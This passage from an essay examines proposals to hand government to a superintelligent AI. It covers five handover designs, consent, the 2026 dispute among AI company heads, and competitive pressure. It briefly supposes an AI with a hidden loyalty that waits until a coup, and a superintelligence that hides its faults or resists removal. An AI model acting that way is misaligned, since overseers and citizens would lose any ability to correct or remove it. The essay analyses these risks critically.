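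Alexander's side reasonably answers that competition can push companies to skip safety tests, and that having many powerful models creates more opportunities for misuse. Ball accepts that complete decentralisation would also be dangerous if it let any malicious person harm thousands of others. Having several strong suppliers under common safety rules may be the best compromise, but it may not last. Forethought compares advanced AI to a natural monopoly, since training a model is very expensive but serving another customer costs little. A government that wants several suppliers in ten years may have to keep buying from the second-best and third-best now.

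### Who authorised the companies to write the rules

Anthropic's instructions to Claude about legitimate power, like any company's definition of political neutrality, affect millions of people who had no part in writing them. According to the company's constitution, current laws and norms make Anthropic responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and it would be dangerous for an AI to choose a different overseer for itself. The constitution does not claim that Anthropic has special wisdom or virtue. OpenAI has put more emphasis on consultation. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their answers with its Model Spec and changed parts of the document.

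The legal answer is reasonable but incomplete. Somebody has to write a model's instructions, and a company that sells a product is normally entitled to decide how it works. The legal answer also gives Claude a good reason not to take on the job of protecting democracy. But permission to make a product doesn't include permission to decide for everybody what counts as an illegitimate use of power. Fair procedures don't give a company that wider permission, as Abiri argues about social media companies. Nor does a survey if the company chooses the questions and decides which answers to adopt, a limit that also applied to Anthropic's earlier experiment with 1,000 Americans.

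According to Görgen, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI since July 2026. Among other things, it would define how companies report incidents. Common standards would make it harder for one company to gain an advantage by being careless. But the three competitors would also be agreeing on the rules for their own supervision, and an error in those rules would affect all of them.

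Abiri proposes shared regulation, in which public law sets binding limits on the companies' rulebooks and the people affected can challenge them. Sanders and Schneier go further, arguing in an essay that the United States should nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them, so that their models serve democratic values instead of profit. Public ownership would make a democratic government responsible for the rules, at least formally. It would also put the most capable AI under one government's control, and Forethought considers that kind of centralisation a factor that makes a coup easier.

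Ordinary users could help supervise AI even if they don't help write the rules. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose letting people who use or are affected by an AI system report problems to an organisation that looks for patterns and acts on them. American health agencies already collect reports of vaccine side effects in this way. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after users began complaining online that it flattered them and supported dangerous ideas, such as stopping their medication. Dai and colleagues note that this problem was easy to spot and entertaining to post about, while a fault affecting only a few people might never have attracted attention.

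Such a system would suit the case of the 100 agencies with one adviser, where no single agency's decisions would stand out but 40 complaints from different agencies about the same contractor might. It would be less useful against an AI with a hidden loyalty that behaved perfectly until the day of a coup. Its usefulness would also depend heavily on who ran it. Dai and colleagues allow for the developer, a customer or an outside organisation to collect the reports, but a developer could quietly ignore the ones that embarrassed it.

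On the democratic account of legitimacy, a legislature could pass a short law and wouldn't have to write a model's whole constitution, just as it doesn't write every police manual. The law could forbid anyone to train an AI to put one person's orders above the law, require companies to publish any change to their rules about political power, and let a court hear complaints from people outside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI could still decide how their models answer most questions, but they would need someone else's agreement to change the rule about helping a president, or their own chief executive, to take power.

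## The proposal to hand government to a superintelligent AI

Some people who work on AI expect superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, and think humanity might do best to deliberately give it final political authority. They call this handover or handoff. They question the assumption that people should keep political power, which underlies rules that forbid an AI to help anyone seize it.

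The writer Scott Alexander defended the idea in an October 2026 essay called "Against Against Handover". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Alexander distinguishes it from successionism, which almost everyone in AI safety rejects and which holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. Supporters of handover still put human interests first, but think an aligned AI (one that reliably pursues the aims people meant it to have) might serve them better if it were in control. Parekh also cites the science writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside AI companies holds some version of this view, as does a larger share of people in core roles inside them. The estimate is Teslo's impression from only a few weeks of talking to such people in San Francisco, rather than a survey result.

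### What people would give up

In March 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes forecasts about AI, distinguished two kinds of handover. In one, AIs make decisions by themselves, officially or in practice. In the other, AIs become able to betray people, who can only trust them not to. Either can happen without the other. If an AI sets every bus timetable in a city but the council can switch it off, the council has handed over little beyond those decisions. If the council still votes on everything but the AI runs the power grid, the banks and the police's weapons, the council can make decisions only as long as the AI allows it.

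A full handover includes both, and amounts to the fifth role, ruling without appeal, for a whole society instead of a bus network. Proposals differ in who sets the AI's aims, who can remove it, and whether people could later return to governing themselves. A right to remove the AI would not guarantee that return, because voters might still have that right after everyone who knew how to run the country without the AI had retired.

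### Five designs, from guardian to god

Alexander describes five designs: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". Parekh places them on a scale that starts from human government today. The first four names refer to familiar kinds of institution. The table shows what each design would involve if a country followed that model closely, though a country could build any of them differently.

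| Design | Who sets the aims | Who can remove the AI | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI (a guardian of the constitution) | Elected politicians, within limits that the founders wrote | Nobody, if the AI also guards its own position | Only with the AI's agreement |
| President Claude (a chief executive) | Voters and the legislature | Voters, or the legislature by impeachment | Yes, at the next election |
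| Parliament of Angels (a legislature of AIs) | Citizens, if each AI represents some of them | Citizens might replace one member but not the whole body | Only if voters can dissolve it |
| Night Watchman (a minimal state) | The founders, who define what it must prevent | Probably nobody | Probably not |
| God (an unlimited ruler) | The AI | Nobody | Only if the AI chooses to hand power back |

Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of the republic founded by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, whose doctrine is called Kemalism. It removed elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and forced others out in 1971 and 1997. A guardian AI would similarly let people govern until it decided they had crossed a line, such as cancelling an election. Constitutional courts also decide when a line has been crossed, but they have no army, so they need other people to carry out their rulings. Voters could hardly have an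 unrestricted right to dismiss the guardian, since part of its job would be to stop a majority that wanted to abolish the constitution.

An AI president with a fixed term and a legislature able to impeach it would hardly be a handover, because it would decide subject to appeal, which is the fourth role. But these safeguards might fail in practice, since a superintelligent president could probably out-argue every rival at election time. A parliament of AIs might contain its own opposition, but not if every member were a copy of the same model.

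In political philosophy, a "night-watchman state" is a government that only protects people from force, theft and fraud. An AI limited to this role would leave people to run their own buses and set their own taxes, so it would interfere with daily life less than an AI president would. It would also be much harder to remove, because a watchman that anybody could switch off could not stop a determined attacker. Its founders would have to decide in advance what counts as an attack. If building a second superintelligence counts, the watchman would stop anyone from creating a rival to it, and people could not undo the decision to install it.

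According to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), Alexander seems to favour the last design in the essay, in which people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and then simply ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish that the AI was fully aligned. It is also unclear who would have to be convinced. If the AI's developers ran the tests and declared it safe, a few hundred people would have made the last political decision for everyone.

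### A slower route

Teslo calls the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover. In its scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The United States and China also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", deterrence in which each could destroy the other's AI computers. If the two governments did not act decisively, superintelligence would arrive in the scenario in 2030. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

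During the delay, the two governments would set the terms and could stop a project that broke them. The plan is to keep every step reversible while researchers learn to align AI. This is far better than a hurried handover by one company. But the final step could not be made reversible by a decade of caution, so the same three questions about aims, removal and undoing would return in 2040.

The plan also has a problem with authorisation. A deal between the United States and China cannot authorise an AI to govern Brazilians or Nigerians, and China's citizens did not elect the government that would sign for them. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. If people lose political influence as their labour becomes less necessary, as the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts, by 2040 they would have little power to refuse the plan.

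### The state as a supplier of services

One argument for handover starts from the everyday work of government, such as collecting rubbish, paying pensions, inspecting restaurants and running courts. People mostly want these services to work and care little about who provides them. If AI can provide each service better, there seems to be no reason to stop before it provides all of them, and it would then seem to be running the state.

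The last step doesn't follow. A city could automate its buses, parks and bin collections while the council still decides how much to spend on each and who should pay. If an AI replaced the council, nobody would be left to tell it which services to provide. Residents also have to pay a city's taxes and obey its rules whether they like the service or not, whereas customers can leave a bad supplier. This compulsion is why philosophers ask a state, but not a supermarket, to justify itself.

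*AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that even AI with human-level general intelligence would not make a bureaucracy without people possible, contrary to an assumption behind the argument. It also traces the dream of superintelligence to the science fiction of the 1990s, but an idea's origin is poor evidence of whether it is true, and AI already does much that was fiction then. The argument about services fails even if a fully automated bureaucracy is possible.

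### Refusing a safer decision-maker

Supporters also argue that handing over power would save lives. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) summarises their case that refusing to let AI take over becomes irrational or even unethical once it can demonstrably prevent disasters and cure diseases better than people can. They point to self-driving cars. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles the company's driverless taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had. Around 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so opponents of driverless cars should acknowledge that delaying a much safer driver means more deaths.

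The comparison with driving is weakened by differences between driving and government. Passengers agree that the goal is to arrive unhurt, and millions of similar journeys show whether a car achieves it. Citizens disagree about the goals of government, and there is only one society to test a superintelligent ruler on. Regulators can also take a car off the road. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about six metres. Driverless cars make life-and-death decisions under a human authority that can remove them, so they are a precedent for the fourth role rather than the fifth.

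Some invented figures show how much the power of removal could be worth even to somebody who cares only about results. Suppose a good AI ruler would save 10,000 lives a year compared with human government. There is a 5 per cent chance that the AI is bad, and a bad one would cost 100,000 lives a year. These are the expected results over 50 years:

| Arrangement | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Permanent AI ruler | 225,000 |
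| Removable ruler, and people dismiss a bad one after a year | 470,000 |
| The same, but people also wrongly dismiss a good one after 25 years | 232,500 |

Being able to dismiss a bad ruler more than doubles the benefit. Even if people were certain to dismiss a good AI halfway through, they would do slightly better than with a permanent one. If the chance of a bad AI were above about 9 per cent, instead of the assumed 5, a permanent AI ruler would be expected to cause more deaths than it prevented. Nobody knows how to estimate that chance to within a few percentage points.

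The last two rows assume that people could recognise a bad AI and remove it. A superintelligence might hide its faults or resist removal, which would make a right to dismiss it useless. That would be a reason to doubt that people should build it, but it wouldn't make a permanent handover safer.

### What people would want if they were wiser

Under the God design, the AI decides for itself what is good. Under an older proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, a superintelligence would do roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write about the risks of superintelligence, gave the proposal its name in 2004.

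Yudkowsky imagined someone who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helpful AI that knows this will hand over box B. For a whole society the procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. The AI models what each person wants, what they believe and how they reason.
2. It predicts how their wishes would change if they learned the facts, thought for longer and heard one another's arguments.
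3. It acts where these improved wishes largely agree, which is what "coherent" refers to.
4. It holds back where they conflict or where its predictions are uncertain. Yudkowsky wanted it to need less agreement to prevent an action than to take one.

This is an attractive way to avoid permanently building today's prejudices into an all-powerful machine. It would have been a disaster, for instance, if an AI built in 1750 had enforced the opinions of its time forever.

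The second step may not have a single answer. A resident who first hears patients describe missing cancer treatment may become a lifelong defender of Route 9, but the same resident might have defended Route 4 after seeing the passenger figures first. Both versions would be well informed, so the AI would have to choose the order in which its imaginary resident learned things. That choice would again give it control of the agenda, in a simulation nobody else can see. The third step may also leave some decisions unmade. If well-informed residents would still disagree about the buses, the AI would hold back, and the city would still need a council.

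Prediction is the weak point today, since language models given hundreds of a person's answers still predict their other answers poorly. A superintelligence would surely do much better, but its work would be harder to check than a poll. Researchers can compare a predicted vote with the real one, but they have nothing to compare with the predicted wishes of a hypothetical wiser person.

Even a perfect extrapolation could not take the place of consent. Doctors may rely on what an unconscious patient would have wanted because they cannot ask, but they have to ask a patient who is awake, even when the family could predict the answer. In 1958 the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to serve people's "real" selves can ignore or oppress actual people while claiming to obey them. The same criticism would apply to a government that followed extrapolated wishes against a majority's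 objections, and to Slater's Landru, which gave people what they would choose with perfect information.

A defender can answer that wiser people might still want to govern themselves, and that a correct extrapolation would then lead the AI to leave them alone. That may well be true, but people would be relying on the AI to discover that they wanted a say, when they could simply tell it. The method is better used for people whom nobody can ask. For example, an AI could represent future generations, who otherwise have no voice, by advising a legislature on what they would probably want from its climate policy.

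### Consent and inevitability

Teslo's case against handover centres on the lack of consent. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under a godlike AI, or where most of humanity would get to agree to the handover. She says people would become "comfortably maintained inhabitants of a civilisation whose direction is no longer ours to decide". Her objection applies even if the AI treats everybody well, and she finds the promised utopia closer to a dystopia.

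A worldwide referendum would answer only part of this, because it would leave out people who were too young to vote or had not been born, and after 40 years they would be most of the adult population. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Few countries have gone that far, but nearly all let later generations amend what earlier ones decided. A permanent handover would take that right away from everyone born afterwards.

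In an October 2026 column for The New York Times, Ezra Klein asked whether readers would press a button that brought cures and cheap energy but permanently removed human control. Klein leaned towards refusing, because people want recognition and struggle as well as prosperity. In *Would I Press the AI Button?*, Fondacaro (2026) replies that this is how the question looks to people at the top of the intellectual hierarchy, since most people already live in a world that others understand better than they do. The reply is fair on the loss of understanding but weak on the loss of control, because a patient who knows nothing about medicine can still change doctors or vote against the health minister.

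Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, argues against the belief that handover will happen whatever anyone wants. He calls this belief the AI industry's "silent consensus" in an essay of that name and in a Harvard lecture, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball says people in the industry accept that AI will run companies and governments because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. Teslo met an employee of a large AI company who shared this view. He said that permanent rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he could see no other option.

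Ball argues against inevitability by pointing out that AI has displaced people more slowly than believers expected. He thinks that if somebody had described today's systems to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is stronger evidence against their timing than against their conclusion, because employers may keep people until AI can do a whole job and then replace them quickly. Ball concedes that he could be wrong, and that if companies run entirely by AI begin to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

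His moral point doesn't depend on the forecast. Being expected to rule doesn't give anyone a right to rule. A widespread belief that a handover is coming can also help bring it about, because people put little work into alternatives they think are hopeless. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, other opponents include the essayist Jack Despain Zhou and Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic and has disavowed the consensus that Ball describes.

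### Whether people could take power back

Some supporters reply that a handover could be temporary. An aligned AI might guide humanity through a dangerous period and then return power, perhaps because it concluded that people wanted to govern themselves. This would work only if people were capable of governing when the AI returned power.

People could lose the ability to govern even if every parliament and ministry stayed open. Suppose an AI drafts a country's budget each year, and ministers study it, ask questions and approve it. They get practice at judging a budget, but not at drafting one, choosing between departments that both need the money, or revising the plan when a bank fails. People learn to judge difficult work largely by having done it, so the ministers' reviews would gradually get worse too. While the AI performed well, nothing would reveal the decline, and paying people to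 maintain the skill would look like a waste.

Early evidence from medicine suggests that people may lose skill when they rely on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain some of the drop, but it appeared within months among experienced specialists.

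After a superintelligence had run a country for 30 years, people might still have the legal right to dismiss it but be afraid to do so, because dismissing it could stop the hospitals. The country's energy, money and laws might work in ways no human had designed. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Institutions do sometimes revive a lost skill. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s and resumed the lessons in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. But the stars had not changed, whereas the country would have changed a great deal, so people might not be able to govern it by relearning their old skills.

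Governments could slow this loss by treating self-government as a skill that needs practice. Each year, a country might have one in ten of its regions, chosen in rotation, write its own budget without AI. Those regions would get somewhat worse budgets, and some residents would be harmed by mistakes that the AI would have avoided. A country would have to accept this harm, much as people accept the disruption of fire drills, to honestly describe its handover as reversible. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, has called for something similar at an earlier stage. It wants governments to receive reports on how much AI companies have automated their own research.

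### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies began to argue publicly about handover. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for their control over the future. At a New York Times conference he rejected a gradual handover as a "terrible idea". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", though neither he nor Altman named Anthropic.

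Three days later Mills reported for Axios that their remarks were aimed at a view widely held inside Anthropic, that people should give superintelligent AI some decision-making power. People familiar with internal discussions told Axios that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. These sources are unnamed, as are the employees whose beliefs they describe, and "some employees" could mean a dozen or a thousand. "Some decision-making power" is also vague, since, as Mowshowitz points out, anyone who lets Claude write software has already given it some.

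Axios also quoted an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

Other evidence came from public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026 he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. In 2024 he predicted that AIs would be leaders who order humans around, but Mills's article shows that he was talking about who would direct work in a research laboratory. His essay from the same year comes closest to politics, suggesting a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward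 in people, perhaps on the basis of human values. Distributing resources is a large part of what governments do, though Amodei offered this as one possibility and not as a plan.

Amodei replied on X the same day. He wrote that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and called the suggestion absurd. He said that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. Castro explains that Amodei distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human control while selling much the same automation. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that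 the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

The distinction between governing and doing tasks is sound, and it matches the difference between a removable AI and a permanent one fairly well. It is least clear when the task is building the next AI. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September. If people stopped understanding how each model makes its successor, they could lose control of society without ever letting an AI govern it. Amodei accepts part of this. He wrote that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive models fully autonomously and that "we may want limits", but he did not say where those limits should be.

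Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders. Parekh lists one of those leaders, the co-founder Tom Brown, as expecting a "handoff", which doesn't mean he wants one. Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. None of the remarks that Axios quoted proposes giving an AI final political authority, so Mowshowitz seems closer to the truth about Amodei's own position. But Amodei's denial can't show what the rest of the company thinks, and Anthropic may well employ many people who favour a handover.

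Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that the whole debate starts too late, because a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build machines that can replace people, and nobody has voted on that. Amodei told CBS in September that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by a group of elected governments, but that it would take years. Societies rarely vote on an invention in advance, and most inventions would have suffered if they had. But skipping the vote is harder to defend when the inventors themselves say their invention could end human control.

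### Is there a stable alternative?

The strongest practical argument for handover is that human control may not last anyway. Suppose two countries are equally rich, and one keeps people in charge of all important decisions while the other lets AI make them. If the first economy grows by 3 per cent a year and the second by 10, the second will be 3.7 times as large after 20 years, with a proportionally larger army. The first country would be under great pressure to copy the second. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, observes that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals were. On this view, people will lose control in any case, so they should hand it over carefully while they can still choose who receives it.

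Mowshowitz accepts much of this reasoning but dislikes its conclusion. Apart from not building superintelligence, every option he has seen seems to him either worse than handover or too unstable to last. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI #197* that AI companies do not have a plan just because they say "handover is not the plan." He thinks most of them know that handover is a bad and unpopular solution but have nothing better, so they talk about democracy and hope to work something out later.

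OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a threshold that a regulator could enforce would be a limit. But a limit that can move whenever developers satisfy a test depends on who sets the test, and competition would push that body to make the test easier.

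The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests using aligned AIs to watch the others and stay ahead of any that are misaligned, while people supervise the whole system. Mowshowitz thinks highly of Barak's post on this, but notes that even this plan needs a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

Mowshowitz's preferred exception, a ban on building superintelligence, has a similar weakness. If every other country complies, the one that cheats stands to gain the most, so a ban is under the same competitive pressure as human control. But inspectors could check for violations of a ban more easily. Training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, whose buildings and electricity use are hard to hide, while nobody can easily see how far a foreign cabinet relies on its AI's advice. Training methods that need less hardware would gradually erode this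 advantage. *AI 2040* centres its plan on a delay, but its deterrence would be a dangerous way to enforce one.

A handover might not end the competition either. If the United States and China each put an AI in charge, the rivalry would continue between the two AIs. They might negotiate better than people do, or one might defeat the other, leaving most of the world under a ruler that somebody else had chosen. Instability is therefore a problem for supporters of handover as well as its opponents, and it does not give an AI or its makers a right to rule. It does give governments a reason to agree on limits early, while people still do enough of the work to enforce them. If governments delay superintelligence and later regret it, they will have lost years of cures and growth, but they can still build it.
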